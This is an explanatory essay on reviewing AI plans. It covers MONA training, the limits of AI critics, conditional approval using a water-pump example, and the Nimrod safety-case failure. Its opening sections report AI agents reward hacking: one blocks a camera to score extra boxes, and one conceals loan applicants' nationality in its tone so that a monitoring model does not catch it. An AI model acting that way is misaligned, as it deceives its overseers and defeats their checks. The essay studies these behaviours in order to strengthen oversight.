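Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Agents trained this way sometimes engage in *reward hacking*, meaning that they earn a high reward by doing something their designers would not want. At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest expected value of

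$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T,$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An action that is useless by itself can therefore be worth learning if it makes a large reward possible later.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces the sum with

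$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

One MONA experiment uses a small grid where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the dishonest one 25, and later rewards count in full, the totals are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training favours cheating. With MONA, blocking the camera loses the agent 0.01 and earns no approval from an overseer who sees no use for it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as cheating.

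*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the results of the original project's neural-network runs and adds a harder test. The test replaces the original overseer, which had perfect foresight, with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating.

| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
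| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the agent or bring back the cheating.

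### The price of understanding every step

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends on what is at stake. If an incomprehensible plan has a chance $q$ of being good, would gain $G$ if it is, and would lose $L$ if it is not, then it is worth trying only when

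$$q>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In a game of Go, where a win and a loss matter about equally, a strange move is worth playing if it has a better than even chance of working. If a plan would either save $10 million or cause $1 billion of damage, reviewers should be about 99% sure it will work before they approve it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, a method for training AI systems not to pursue long-term plans that people can't evaluate, because they thought the possible harm from AI systems was still limited.

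MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only a single step, so developers have to divide the work into steps small enough for an overseer to judge. It removes the reward for planning a longer deception but does not guarantee that the agent will never carry one out.

### Can other AI systems check a strange plan?

Optimists argue that checking a plan is easier than inventing it. One AI system can criticise another's plan, explain it in simpler terms or simulate its effects. Thompson could not have designed his circuit by hand, but a fairly simple program helped him find which cells the circuit needed. A capable AI could run thousands of such experiments on a plan and give a reviewer the few results that matter.

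Pessimists reply that a planner can learn what its reviewers fail to notice. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

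With ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions still depended on nationality, which it conveyed through its tone. It wrote that one Welsh applicant's finances showed "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that the same figures left an English applicant with "very little disposable income". The agent and the monitor were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a planner does not have to be more capable than its reviewer to get something past the reviewer. Agents trained with MONA did not do this.

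Adding simulation to the training did not solve the problem. When the researchers based the overseer's approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone. A simulation is more trustworthy as a final check if nobody has used it to train the planner.

Adding more critics may not help much either. *Future-as-Label*, a 2026 paper on training forecasters, points out that a model acting as judge re-examines the information the forecaster had, and can pass on its own biases. Critics can therefore share mistakes, as programmers did when writing separate versions of the same program. If 15% of flaws are invisible to all of them, three critics together miss at least 15%, even if each catches 80% alone.

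A planner can also keep trying. If reviewers wrongly approve 1% of bad plans, and a planner submits 100 different bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%,$$

assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Reviewers should therefore know how many earlier versions they or others have rejected.

The optimists' case is much stronger when a critic can point to something a person can verify, such as a wrong calculation or a failed measurement, than when the critic offers only an opinion that the plan is sound. These experiments used small tasks and older models, so they cannot show how the results would change with a planner far more capable than everyone checking its plans.

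### Approval with conditions

Reviewers who cannot establish that a plan is safe can still approve part of it, on conditions that would limit the damage if they are wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that human approval becomes largely a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, time to assess it, and the authority and means to intervene. It recommends granting limited permissions and requiring further authorisation for steps that could have larger consequences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a continuing loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, so reviewers' work continues after they approve a plan.

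Imagine that an AI system proposes a new schedule for a city's 40 water pumping stations. Instead of running for hours at a time, the pumps would run in short bursts every ten minutes, which should save $2 million a year in electricity. The city's engineers have never seen such a schedule and cannot follow all the reasoning behind it. They might approve it on these terms:

| Condition | In this case |
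|---|---|
| Stated assumption with an observable sign | The bursts do not disturb the supply, so pressure at ten sensors stays between 3 and 6 bar |
| Limit on scale | Two stations for three months, neither supplying a hospital |
| Reversible first step | The old schedule stays loaded, and an operator can restore it within a minute |
| Stopping rule | A separate controller restores the old schedule if any sensor is out of range for ten seconds |
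| Fresh approval | Required for more stations, new software, new pumps or different pressure limits |

In the third week, one sensor reads 2.8 bar for 12 seconds, below the 3 bar limit, and the controller restores the old schedule. The AI system argues convincingly that the dip was harmless and suggests lowering the limit to 2.5 bar. NASA reviewers accepted increasingly severe O-ring damage in much the same way, with a reasonable explanation each time. Here, changing the limit requires a new approval, and the reviewers would have to judge the change against the original reason for choosing 3 bar.

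If all stations save equally, the conditions cost about $475,000 over three months, because two stations save about $25,000 and all 40 would have saved $500,000. That cost is worthwhile if the full schedule could cause $50 million of damage and the trial lowers the probability of that damage by more than about one percentage point.

The trial could still miss a serious problem. Suppose the old schedule put a pipe through four pressure cycles a day and the new one puts it through 144. If the pipe lasts for 500,000 cycles, its life falls from about 340 years to less than ten, but it would not fail in the first three months. The engineers could test a piece of pipe in a laboratory at one cycle every ten seconds and reach 500,000 in 58 days, but they would do so only if somebody had thought of wear. That test would also miss pressure waves that build up only when many stations pump together,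 so there is a good reason to move from two stations to five before trying all 40.

Reviewers can find some of these assumptions by working on the plan before it is complete. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of software developers, found that agents working entirely alone often filled gaps in their instructions badly. One developer was "not even sure what reasoning [agents] are using". Agreeing on the requirements first gives reviewers something definite to monitor, even if they never fully understand the planner's method.

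### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 is a hard test for conditional approval because it followed a long, formal review. The British military aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the wider causes for the British government.

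Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to operate, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work, which Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish", cost more than £400,000 and missed the danger from the hot pipe and the refuelling system.

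He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He may have overestimated how easily others would have found the cause, because he already knew where to look. But he also found the documents "riddled with errors", a criticism that does not depend on knowing about the fire.

Unlike an unprecedented design, the Nimrod had a long record, and that record made people less careful. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. But Risktec reports that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. Nimrods had therefore flown with all three flaws for at most 17 years, and earlier flights were poor evidence of whether the aircraft was safe with all of them.

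Some of the conditions in the water example might have helped. A rule requiring new approval after every change would have given engineers a reason in 1979 and 1989 to examine how the new equipment affected the old. A stopping rule might have made somebody investigate the earlier incidents, which Risktec says should have been a "wake up call". The other conditions would have helped less, because nobody can watch for signs of a danger that is missing from the list, and a crew cannot reverse a fire in flight.

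The conditions could also have become mere paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the Nimrod safety case as "a documentary rather than analytical exercise". The reviewers had nearly four years and an independent adviser, but that was not enough to prevent this.

In the water example, the city could test its reviewers by planting ten known faults in the documents. If they found only three, the city would know not to put much trust in their approval of the rest. It could also make the approval expire every month, so that the old schedule returned unless an engineer had examined the pressure readings and signed off on them. The Nimrod, by contrast, kept flying whether or not anyone had found its faults.
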